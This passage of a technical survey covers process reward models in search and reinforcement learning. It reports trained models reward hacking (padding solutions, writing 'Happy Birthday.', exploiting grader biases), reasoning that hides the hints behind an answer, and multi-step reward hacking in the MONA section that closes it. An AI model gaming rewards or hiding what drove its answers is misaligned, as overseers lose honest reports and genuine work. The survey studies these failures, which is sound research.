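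A step can be correct and still make the problem impossible to solve. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 − 3 = 1 is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24. The step 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1, 2 and 12, which multiply to 24. A PRM that checks only correctness would rate both steps as correct.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore argue that search should score a partial solution by how likely it is to lead to a right answer. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns to estimate this from answer labels alone. Each partial solution x gets the label y of the finished solution it came from, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimizes the squared error (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's score.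 The score that minimizes this error is the average label of all the training solutions that begin with x. If seven of the ten solutions that share an opening reach the right answer, the ideal score for that opening is 0.7. An ORM's running score estimates the same thing, so the new part is using the estimate to guide the search.

The argument holds where correct steps often lead to dead ends. In the Game of 24, labels for "correct" steps matched labels for "correct and helpful" steps only 56.9% of the time. Steering by correctness failed there, while the OVM raised the share of right answers in the final pool from about 10% to 80%. On GSM8K the labels matched 98.6% of the time, and the two kinds of grader did equally well. Rollout labels also measure how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, which makes them unreliable for finding errors but helps in search.

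Steering with the OVM helped most when few candidates were sampled. In the Game of 24, it solved 78.7% of problems with 20 candidates per step, while an ORM choosing among 20 finished solutions solved 65.3%. With 100, the figures were 98.3% and 95.3%. On GSM8K with the stronger of two generators, the OVM led by less than one percentage point at 20 and had no lead at 100. These figures slightly overstate the OVM's performance, because the researchers reported its best result from several beam sizes.

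In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried having a reward model choose after every step instead of among finished solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. A likely explanation is that when the reward model wrongly rejects a good partial solution, the program drops it and cannot recover it later. Correct steps that lead to dead ends are an unlikely cause, since correct steps on GSM8K nearly always help.

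### When search beats plain sampling

Snell and colleagues compared the methods with equal computation on the 500 MATH test problems, using Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with only a few solutions per problem. Its lead shrank as the number of solutions grew towards 256, where it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst.

The result also depended on difficulty. The researchers sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N, probably because the generator rarely reached a correct answer without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

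Using the best method for each difficulty group nearly matched or beat best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem. A practical system would need to identify hard problems with much less computation.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and several public PRMs. For small generators, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. For 72-billion-parameter generators, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty. Liu and colleagues think larger models reason well enough not to need help with each step.

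The results also depended on the PRM. Search could do worse than majority voting when it used PRMs trained on other models' solutions, such as the one from *Math-Shepherd*. It kept improving as the budget grew when guided by stronger PRMs from Qwen and Skywork.

Even with a strong PRM, tree search may not beat best-of-N. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator with Qwen's own PRM. Beam search reached at most 71.9% accuracy and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, compared with 72.7% for the best version of best-of-8. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to act on the early scores, whereas best-of-N can rely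 on the late ones.

### Solutions that fool the grader

A search can favour solutions that the grader overrates, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality *over-optimization*. Its counterpart in training is reward hacking. Snell and colleagues saw beam search produce some solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps and others that were only one or two steps long. Liu and colleagues found that one PRM gave high scores to short, wrong responses, so searching with it led to wrong answers.

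Selection among finished solutions has the same weakness in a milder form. On the easiest fifth of MATH problems, the ORM that Lightman and colleagues trained did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, while their PRM did not. But when Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on the same human labels, PRM800K, and used it on solutions from a different generator, PaLM 2, they found that best-of-N alone was enough to exploit its mistakes. They switched to rollout labels from PaLM 2.

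Search can also fail by discarding every good path. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies this by measuring *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, a single solution from PRM-guided search was right over 20 percentage points more often than a single ordinary sample. With 32 solutions per problem, ordinary sampling had higher coverage, by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH, even though search generated about eight candidates for every path it kept.

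The researchers found that in 77% to 89% of the failures of OVM-guided search, the OVM had at some step rejected every partial solution from which the generator could still reach the right answer. Coverage overstates the practical loss, however, because a user still has to recognize the one right solution among 32.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate when a search becomes too wide. They assume that one candidate is right and the rest are wrong, that the right one is better by Δ, and that the grader adds random noise of typical size σ to each score. The best of n − 1 wrong candidates then gains roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

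n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about two candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the grader therefore allows a much wider search.

The formula describes a worst case because it assumes that every candidate added to the pool is wrong. If a fixed share of the new candidates were right and the noise were independent, a larger pool should help. Over-optimization in practice probably comes from systematic errors, such as a bias toward short solutions, which a search can exploit repeatedly.

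Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored the steps, keeping four paths and considering 16 candidates at a time raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single solution. When the score instead measured how predictable the text was under the generator's own probabilities, accuracy stayed level for one generator and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. The results therefore depended heavily on the grader. The experiment tested at most four paths, and accuracy with the PRM showed no lasting decline in that range. It did not compare search with best-of-N or voting using equal compute.

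### Models that already reason at length

Most of this evidence comes from models that write short, orderly solutions. A reasoning model already does some of the searching within one chain. This makes it harder to steer from outside, because a PRM that rejects a chain at its first mistake may discard one the model would have corrected. When a company hides the reasoning, its customers cannot steer it, but they can still sample several answers and choose one.

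Extra sampling can still help these models. Liu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and paired it with the best combination of PRM and selection or search method. The model beat OpenAI's o1 on MATH-500 and both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on a 2024 American competition. The larger models had only one chain per problem, so the result shows the benefit of extra computation rather than better reasoning by the small model.

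*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared ways of using computation at answer time on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in all cases. Reasoning models fell into two groups that differed in how the quality of their reasoning chains varied with length and problem difficulty, so a method tuned on one model may not suit another. None of these studies tested models as capable as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

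## Training a model on step rewards

Step scores can also serve as rewards for training the generator itself with reinforcement learning. Early attempts brought little benefit. At DeepMind, rewards from a PRM did no better than rewards from an ORM, and *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain from PRMs trained on automatic labels at only 1% to 2%.

### One reward at the end, or one at each step

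When training rewards only the final answer, the generator writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks their answers. Training then makes every token of a correct solution more likely and every token of an incorrect one less likely. Yang and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check large numbers of solutions without human help.

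The method stops working when every solution in the group fails. DeepSeek's algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average, so identical rewards teach the model nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G solutions, all the rewards are the same with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a group of eight, the chance that every answer fails is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often this happens in *VeriGate*. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

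Step rewards could help with these problems, because a solution with four sound steps and one mistake can earn more than a solution that goes wrong at once. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, step t gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values give less weight to later rewards.

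### What goes wrong when the scores add up

If γ is 1 and a PRM gives 0.9 to any step without an error, five good steps earn 4.5 in total, while twenty trivial ones, such as restatements of the question, earn 18, so the model can raise its reward by padding its solutions.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a related failure in practice. In one example, a solution had three planning steps and six solving steps. Their PRM scored the first four steps between 0.75 and 0.99 but gave negative scores to four of the last five. The scores from the first step onwards added up to +2.54, so training would have made that step more likely even though the solution went wrong. The model eventually learned to write plans without ever solving the problem. Both of their runs with summed step rewards collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on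 five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

### Rewarding progress

One repair is to reward the *change* in the chance of success. If pₜ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step t, the reward is

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

Each step's reward is the change it makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer, which is called the step's *advantage* in reinforcement learning. When these rewards are added up, the sum *telescopes*, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel and leave pₙ − p₀, the chance after the last step minus the chance before the first. Restating the question twenty times earns nothing because it leaves the chance unchanged.

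Setlur and colleagues combine the advantage with the usual reward for a right answer. Training treats step t as if it had earned

Qₜ + αAₜ

where Qₜ is the chance that the model in training will succeed after the step, Aₜ is the change in a second model's chance of success, and α sets the weight of that change. Each step gets only its own Aₜ. If it also got the later ones, they would telescope to the final result minus the chance before the step, and training would learn little that the answer had not already told it.

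Setlur and colleagues call the second model the *prover*. It has to differ from the model in training, because the algorithm already compares each step with that model's average chance of success. It also needs the right level of skill. Suppose the model in training has a 10% chance of success after one step and a 30% chance after another. If the prover is the same model with four attempts and a perfect checker, its chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap between the steps grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap almost disappears. A very weak prover fails after every step, so its results don't distinguish the steps either.

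The team trained PRMs to predict the prover's advantages and used them to train Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was over 7% higher than with an ORM's rewards, and the models needed about a sixth of the training samples to match the ORM's results. The small model was the better prover for both, even though each model in training soon overtook it. Training on progress also kept the solutions more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with an ORM found a right answer less often than the model it had started from, and much less often than the one trained on progress.

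A reward for progress can favor an incorrect step. In the lucky solution to the pen problem, the second mistake raised the success rate from 1 in 8 to 7 in 8, so it would earn a bonus of 0.75. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they think a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Their method gives up part of what Lightman and colleagues wanted from step labels.

### The weakest step, and the chance of staying on course

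Cheng and colleagues kept a PRM that judges correctness and changed how its scores count. Best-of-N often ranks solutions by their lowest step score, so they made training pursue the same goal. In their method, PURE, if step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one are also penalized for leading to it, and steps after it do not count. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−rₜ/T), with T = 0.1 in the main experiments, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For the nine-step solution, a milder setting of T changed the first step's credit from +2.54 to −0.14. Every step then had negative credit, with the lowest value, −0.32, at the first mistake.

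Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed *conditional reward modelling* (CRM). Let hₜ be the probability that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The chance that a whole solution stays on course is

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

and the reward for step t is rₜ = log(1 − hₜ). These rewards add up to log S, so they telescope like rewards for progress, but on a logarithmic scale. No reward exceeds zero, so an extra step can never raise the total.

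The table applies the four rules to the padding example. For the progress rule, it assumes that the useful steps raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9 and the trivial ones leave it at 0.3. For the other three rules, every step scores 0.9.

| Rule | Five useful steps | Twenty trivial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.5 | 18 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lowest score (PURE) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
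| Sum of logarithms (CRM) | −0.53 | −2.11 |

CRM assumes that a solution never recovers once it has gone wrong. That fits short solutions written in order, but not those in which a reasoning model backtracks to correct a mistake. The method also depends heavily on labels that mark the first error. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the grader without these labels, the solution it chose from 128 was correct for 38.2% of MATH-500 problems. Accuracy rose to 47.6% with labels for a tenth of the faulty solutions and to 56.6% with labels for all of them.

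### How the repairs perform

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward. The table below shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. It also includes PRIME, which learns its step rewards from answers during training.

| Reward | Without the answer key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
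| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Training with CRM and no answer key gave better results on average than training with the answer key alone. However, three of the six benchmarks are short competitions with 100 questions in total, so a few lucky answers can shift the average. CRM also depended partly on known answers, because its grader had learned from the rollout labels of *Math-Shepherd*. With the ordinary PRM, reward rose while accuracy fell, as the model filled its solutions with repetition.

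In their own tests, Cheng and colleagues averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks when training with PURE's step rewards alone and 48.3% with rewards for right answers alone. Step rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as answer rewards in about 30% of the training steps. The best average, 53.3%, came from combining step rewards with the answer key for a tenth of the problems. Almost all of that gain comes from one set of 40 competition questions, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46%. Two other base models also did best with the combination, so it may help, but probably by less than the five-benchmark average suggests, and the evidence for faster training looks stronger.

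PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Without an answer key, the model began to exploit the PRM at about training step 270, and its answers got worse as its reward rose. It wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it did not mark down a harmless opening. In another version, a poorly chosen baseline penalized solutions for having more steps, so the model put everything into one very long step.

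Rewarding correct final answers also has weaknesses. In a run that combined this reward with step rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer-checking program accepted these solutions, the PRM did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues suggest using checkers that write out an analysis, which might detect such patterns.

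### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several research projects, lists the company's reasons. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to judge. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up with the generator complicates the whole process.

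The first two objections matter most for long chains, where blank lines are poor boundaries between steps and a mistake may be corrected before the end. The third is consistent with what happened to PURE without an answer key. DeepSeek's account is evidence that a very capable model can learn to reason without step rewards, but it is not a controlled comparison and does not show whether later repairs would have helped.

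Training on answer rewards alone also produced a version of R1 whose output mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company then collected thousands of examples of more natural reasoning, trained the model on those first and added a reward for using one language consistently. Similarly, in DeepMind's experiment, training a model to imitate people's written steps reduced trace errors more than step labels did.

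### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

Jia and colleagues make a theoretical case against the need for step rewards, since their theorem puts learning from totals within a polynomial factor of learning from steps. The result depends on *coverage*, which compares what the trained model will do with what the data contain:

C = max [d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)]

Here d is the probability of reaching situation s and taking step a, and the maximum runs over all situations and steps.

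Suppose a task has 20 choices, each between a good and a bad option. The model that produced the data picked at random, and the new model always picks the good option. If the situation at each choice is the same whatever came before, each good step is twice as common in the new model's runs as in the data, so C is 2. But a run of 20 good choices is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common. A simple analysis of outcome feedback would depend on this larger ratio, since only whole runs have rewards, but Jia and colleagues show that it can depend on C instead.

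Errors in a learned reward can cancel. The reward might be too high for an early step and too low for a later one, so that the total looks right. A new model that takes only the early step would then receive too much reward. The proof shows that this cannot happen often in common situations. Suppose many solutions pass through the same situation, and what follows depends only on that situation. Every way of reaching it can then occur with every way of continuing. If the errors before that point varied a lot, the errors in the totals would vary too, and this would show up in the data. The remaining bad situations must be rare in the data, and the new model can reach each of them at most C times as often. Applying this argument step by step along a solution shows that the error grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially.

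For a language model, each situation includes all the text so far, so C in the example would be a million as well. The theorem also leaves out several practical problems.

- *Computation*: It assumes that the learner can find the step rewards that best fit the totals. GRPO never tries to do this.
- *Exploration*: The data are fixed in advance and must already contain the useful steps. If a model has never solved a problem, more data of the same kind may not help.
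- *Noisy graders*: The totals are exact sums of the true step rewards. A human rater or a learned ORM gives no such guarantee.

The theorem is also limited when the total reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck then gets the full reward, and a learner that fits the data perfectly will not score it lower. The theorem compares two ways of learning to get right answers, but does not show that outcome feedback can teach sound reasoning.

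A second theorem supports rewards for progress. For any model μ, the expected performance of another model π equals μ's performance plus the sum of μ's advantages at each step π takes. The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the advantages also maximizes performance. The advantages of any model can therefore serve as an ideal PRM. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that the choice of prover matters a great deal, because the theorem identifies the best model that training could reach, while their experiments measured how quickly training approached it.

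The same does not hold for the chance of success itself, which an ordinary rollout label estimates. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which a model that maximizes the sum of these chances over the steps falls short of the best possible reward by at least a third of the full range. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a model with a strong prover's chance of success as the reward. The model only rephrased the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

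The guarantee for advantages still holds when the grader makes some errors, but the loss it permits grows with the square root of a coverage number. Here, that number compares the grader's data with *any* model that training might produce. A model that has learned to write "Happy Birthday." produces text far outside those data, so the guarantee gives little protection against reward hacking.

### Adding step rewards to an answer check

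PRIME keeps training its grader on the generator's newest solutions. The grader uses the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, which come from comparing two copies of a language model. Its training labels are the results of the answer check, so nobody has to label steps. Because the grader learns alongside the generator, PRIME avoids the separate retraining process that DeepSeek objected to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME adds the step rewards to the answer reward and subtracts the average for the other solutions in the group.

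The gains in independent tests are small. Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 48.9% for a model trained with PRIME, against 48.3% for their own training on answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also found a lead of under one point for PRIME. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only on tasks where the outcome is simply right or wrong.

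VeriGate uses step rewards more sparingly. If some solutions in a group are right and others are wrong, it trains on the answers alone, exactly as GRPO does. If all of them are right, it leaves the PRM off, since the model has already solved the problem. The PRM takes over only when all of them are wrong. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores in that solution, cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ. Training compares this sum with the average over every step in the group:

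Aⱼ = (cⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

The table shows averages over six benchmarks for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. "Gated" means the PRM was active only when every solution failed.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO (a modified version) | 26.6% |
| PRM, one score per solution | 10.0% |
| PRM, one score per solution, gated | 26.7% |
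| PRM, step rewards | 21.7% |
| PRM, step rewards, gated (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than the form of the step rewards. Adding it raised the crude version, which multiplies the step scores into a single reward, from 10.0% to 26.7%. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, which is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark. The gain is about 3 percentage points, and the lead over Dr. GRPO is only 1.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate beat GRPO by 1.6 points.

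Agrawal and colleagues also tested for reward hacking by having a second PRM grade the results. The model trained on one PRM score per solution got 0.51 from the PRM it had trained on, but only 0.03 from the second. The model trained with VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14. The first model had apparently learned to score well with one particular PRM. Fewer than 2% of the answers from either model were correct.

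VeriGate provably ignores any change that shifts or rescales all the summed rewards for a problem equally, but this does not rule out padding. Suppose a group contains one failed solution with five steps and another with twenty, and the PRM gives every step 0.9. The summed rewards average 8.1, so all five steps in the short solution count as worse than average and the first eleven in the long one count as better. The gate limits how often this can happen, but it also uses the PRM where it is least reliable. On DAPO-MATH, the PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions.

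### When no program can check the answer

Answers in medicine or reading comprehension can be right in many different wordings. For such tasks, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, proposed *probabilistic process supervision*. They give the model a question together with its reference answer, have it write several chains that lead there, and keep the chain that makes the reference answer most probable. They then cut each new chain into equal pieces and reward piece i by

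max over s of [log π(s | question, chain up to i) − log π(s | question, masked chain)]

where s is any closing part of the chosen chain and π is the model's own probability. A piece scores well if the text so far makes the rest of a good chain easier to predict. The last piece instead scores the log probability of the reference answer. A weighted average, with more weight on later pieces, becomes one reward for the whole chain.

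As in VeriGate, this reward applies only when every answer in the group fails. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 70.7% on DROP, a reading test, and 24.3% on medical questions, while the best competing methods reached 68.4% and 22.9%. These scores average the verdicts of three language-model judges. Accuracy depended on the quality of the chosen chain, and when Zhong and colleagues picked one at random, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, lower than with no process reward.

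The method still needs a reference answer for every question, so it helps when answers are hard to compare, but not when nobody knows the answer. It also rewards resemblance to a chain that the model wrote after seeing the answer, and that chain might contain the same gaps as the model's other reasoning.

With proofs, there may be no short answer to compare, and the reasoning itself is the result. DeepSeek returned to grading the reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It used scores from human experts to train a grader that read a proof, listed its problems and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second grader checked whether the listed problems were real, so that the first could not earn rewards by inventing them. DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's scores as rewards and also rewarding the model for assessing its own proofs accurately. As this model improved, its harder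 proofs became new training material for the grader. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

The grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses two of DeepSeek's earlier objections. It writes an analysis of the whole proof, so nobody has to divide the proof into steps, and it keeps learning as the prover changes. But the prover receives a single score for each proof, so the paper is evidence for judging the reasoning instead of the answer, not for rewarding each step separately.

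### When each approach works

Rewarding right answers works well when a program can check them and the model already solves some of its training problems. Step rewards are most clearly useful when the model never succeeds, since more sampling from the same model may not help. Easier problems or better worked examples might serve the same purpose with fewer resources, but few of these experiments tested those alternatives.

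The successful experiments with step rewards also share some favourable conditions. Almost all used mathematics, models with at most 9 billion parameters and solutions that divide easily into steps. Cheng and colleagues reported each model's best saved version, which partly hides the effects of training for too long. DeepSeek used a far larger model and much longer chains of reasoning, so its experience does not contradict these results. Nobody has yet compared the repaired step rewards with answer rewards at that scale.

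A PRM's score on a test such as ProcessBench may not predict how well it will train a generator. The PRM behind PURE scored 57.5, slightly above the best published result its developers knew of, but still gave good scores to empty solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge a PRM by the model trained with it. This requires a full training run that is long enough to expose the PRM's mistakes.

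## Whether rewarded reasoning is honest reasoning

OpenAI also defended process supervision on safety grounds, arguing in 2023 that rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues added that such reasoning should be easier for people to inspect. Like Ought, they argued that step rewards give a model less incentive to reach good-looking results by bad means.

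Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss researchers call an *alignment tax*. A large loss discourages adoption because developers are under pressure to release the most capable model they can. OpenAI said process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because its PRM had outperformed its ORM. If that held generally, companies would have a commercial reason to choose the safer method.

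The claim combines two uses of a process reward model (PRM). The better performance came from using the PRM to choose among finished solutions, while the safety benefit would come from using it to train the generator. Later training on step rewards has had mixed results, so the alignment tax of training the generator this way can be positive or negative, even within mathematics.

### Do step rewards make reasoning sounder?

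In DeepMind's 2022 comparison, trace errors fell mainly because models imitated human solutions, and step labels added little. Clearer evidence comes from chess, where a program can check much of what a model writes. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call *verifiable process supervision* (VPS) to train models to find the best move in a position.

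They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 sample analyses with a fixed layout. Each sample covers three candidate moves and uses set phrases to state whether each move captures a piece, gives check or forces checkmate, how large an advantage it brings, how likely it is to win and how the game might continue. Because the wording is fixed, a simple program can pick out each claim and check it against the rules of chess or calculations by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, without needing a language model to interpret the text.

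During reinforcement learning, each kind of claim earns a score from 0 to 1. A stated chance of winning gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and nothing if it is off by more than 10. Between those limits the score falls in a straight line, so an error of 5 points earns about 0.5. A seventh score checks whether the model chose the move to which it had given the highest chance of winning. The total reward is

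R = R_format + R_answer + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇)

where R_answer measures the quality of the chosen move, r₁ to r₇ are the seven scores, and λ, set to 1, balances the reasoning against the answer.

The weights w add up to 1 and shift towards whatever the model does worst. Apart from a minimum that keeps every claim in play, each weight is proportional to

exp((1 − μₖ) / T)

where μₖ is the model's recent average score on claims of type k, and T controls how sharply the weights differ. With T = 1, a type of claim that averages 0.1 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one that averages 0.9. Models soon learned to recognise checks, so that weight fell to its minimum. Predicting how the game would continue was the hardest part and got the most weight.

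The table compares VPS with training on the answer reward alone for two 8-billion-parameter models. All versions began with the sample analyses.

| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chose the move it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, sample analyses only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, answer rewards | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
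| Qwen3, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, sample analyses only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, answer rewards | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Both kinds of reward improved play by about the same amount, but answer rewards made the analyses worse. The Llama-based model ended up contradicting its own figures in nearly 70% of positions.

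Some of this damage comes from missing claims instead of false ones, because the test counts an unstated chance of winning as an error of 100 points. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers, the average error reached that maximum, which suggests that the model had stopped giving the figures, which its reward did not require. The comparison also favours VPS because it measures what VPS rewards. Still, three language-model judges also rated VPS higher, giving the VPS-trained Qwen model's analyses an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those of an equally accurate model trained with answer rewards but without the sample analyses.

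Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Accuracy was 76.0% with answer rewards and 76.3% with VPS, but the share of correct calculations was 65.8% with answer rewards and 90.5% with VPS. The final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning 62.1% of the time with answer rewards and 88.9% with VPS. When the team rewarded only correct calculations, those improved just as much, but the final answer matched the reasoning 81.7% of the time, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

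Step rewards can therefore make reasoning sounder without lowering accuracy, but mainly in the ways the grader checks. Like Lean, a program that checks arithmetic cannot check whether a calculation fits the story. Kim and colleagues measured errors across all solutions, so their figures do not show how many right answers rested on faulty reasoning.

When GPT-4o-mini, a broader grader, scored the chess analyses during training, other judges rated the results below those from VPS. The trained model had begun to write as if it were thinking out loud and questioning itself, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded this careful-sounding style over factual accuracy.

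### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

The steps in a solution can all be correct even if they did not produce the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. A process reward model (PRM) cannot check this, because its only input is the text.

A common test uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

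*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

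Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. Acknowledgment was most common for hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%), and least common for hints that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

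The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 59% in Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* Young measured 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 94.8% with a combination of keyword rules and other language models. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made models more likely to mention them. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), one Qwen model ranks first by one method and seventh by another.

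Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence far more often than a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, which did so 7% of the time. In another experiment, they found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. If process reward models have the same effect, process supervision could make a model's written reasoning more correct but less honest.

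*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Unlike these studies, Kim and colleagues compared step rewards with answer rewards. They altered the models' chess analyses and checked whether the chosen move changed. When they altered which move had the best stated chance of winning, the model trained with VPS changed its choice in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on answer rewards. The written figures therefore had much more influence after VPS, which its seventh score encourages. But the test cannot show where the figures came from, since a model might settle on a move first and then write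 figures to match.

### Approving one action at a time

A model that works in several stages can also cheat through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call this *multi-step reward hacking*. Their method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), grades actions, such as writing a file or making a decision, instead of single lines of reasoning.

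Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to prepare a later cheat. MONA cuts off this credit by setting the discount factor γ to 0. Each action earns only

rₜ + aₜ

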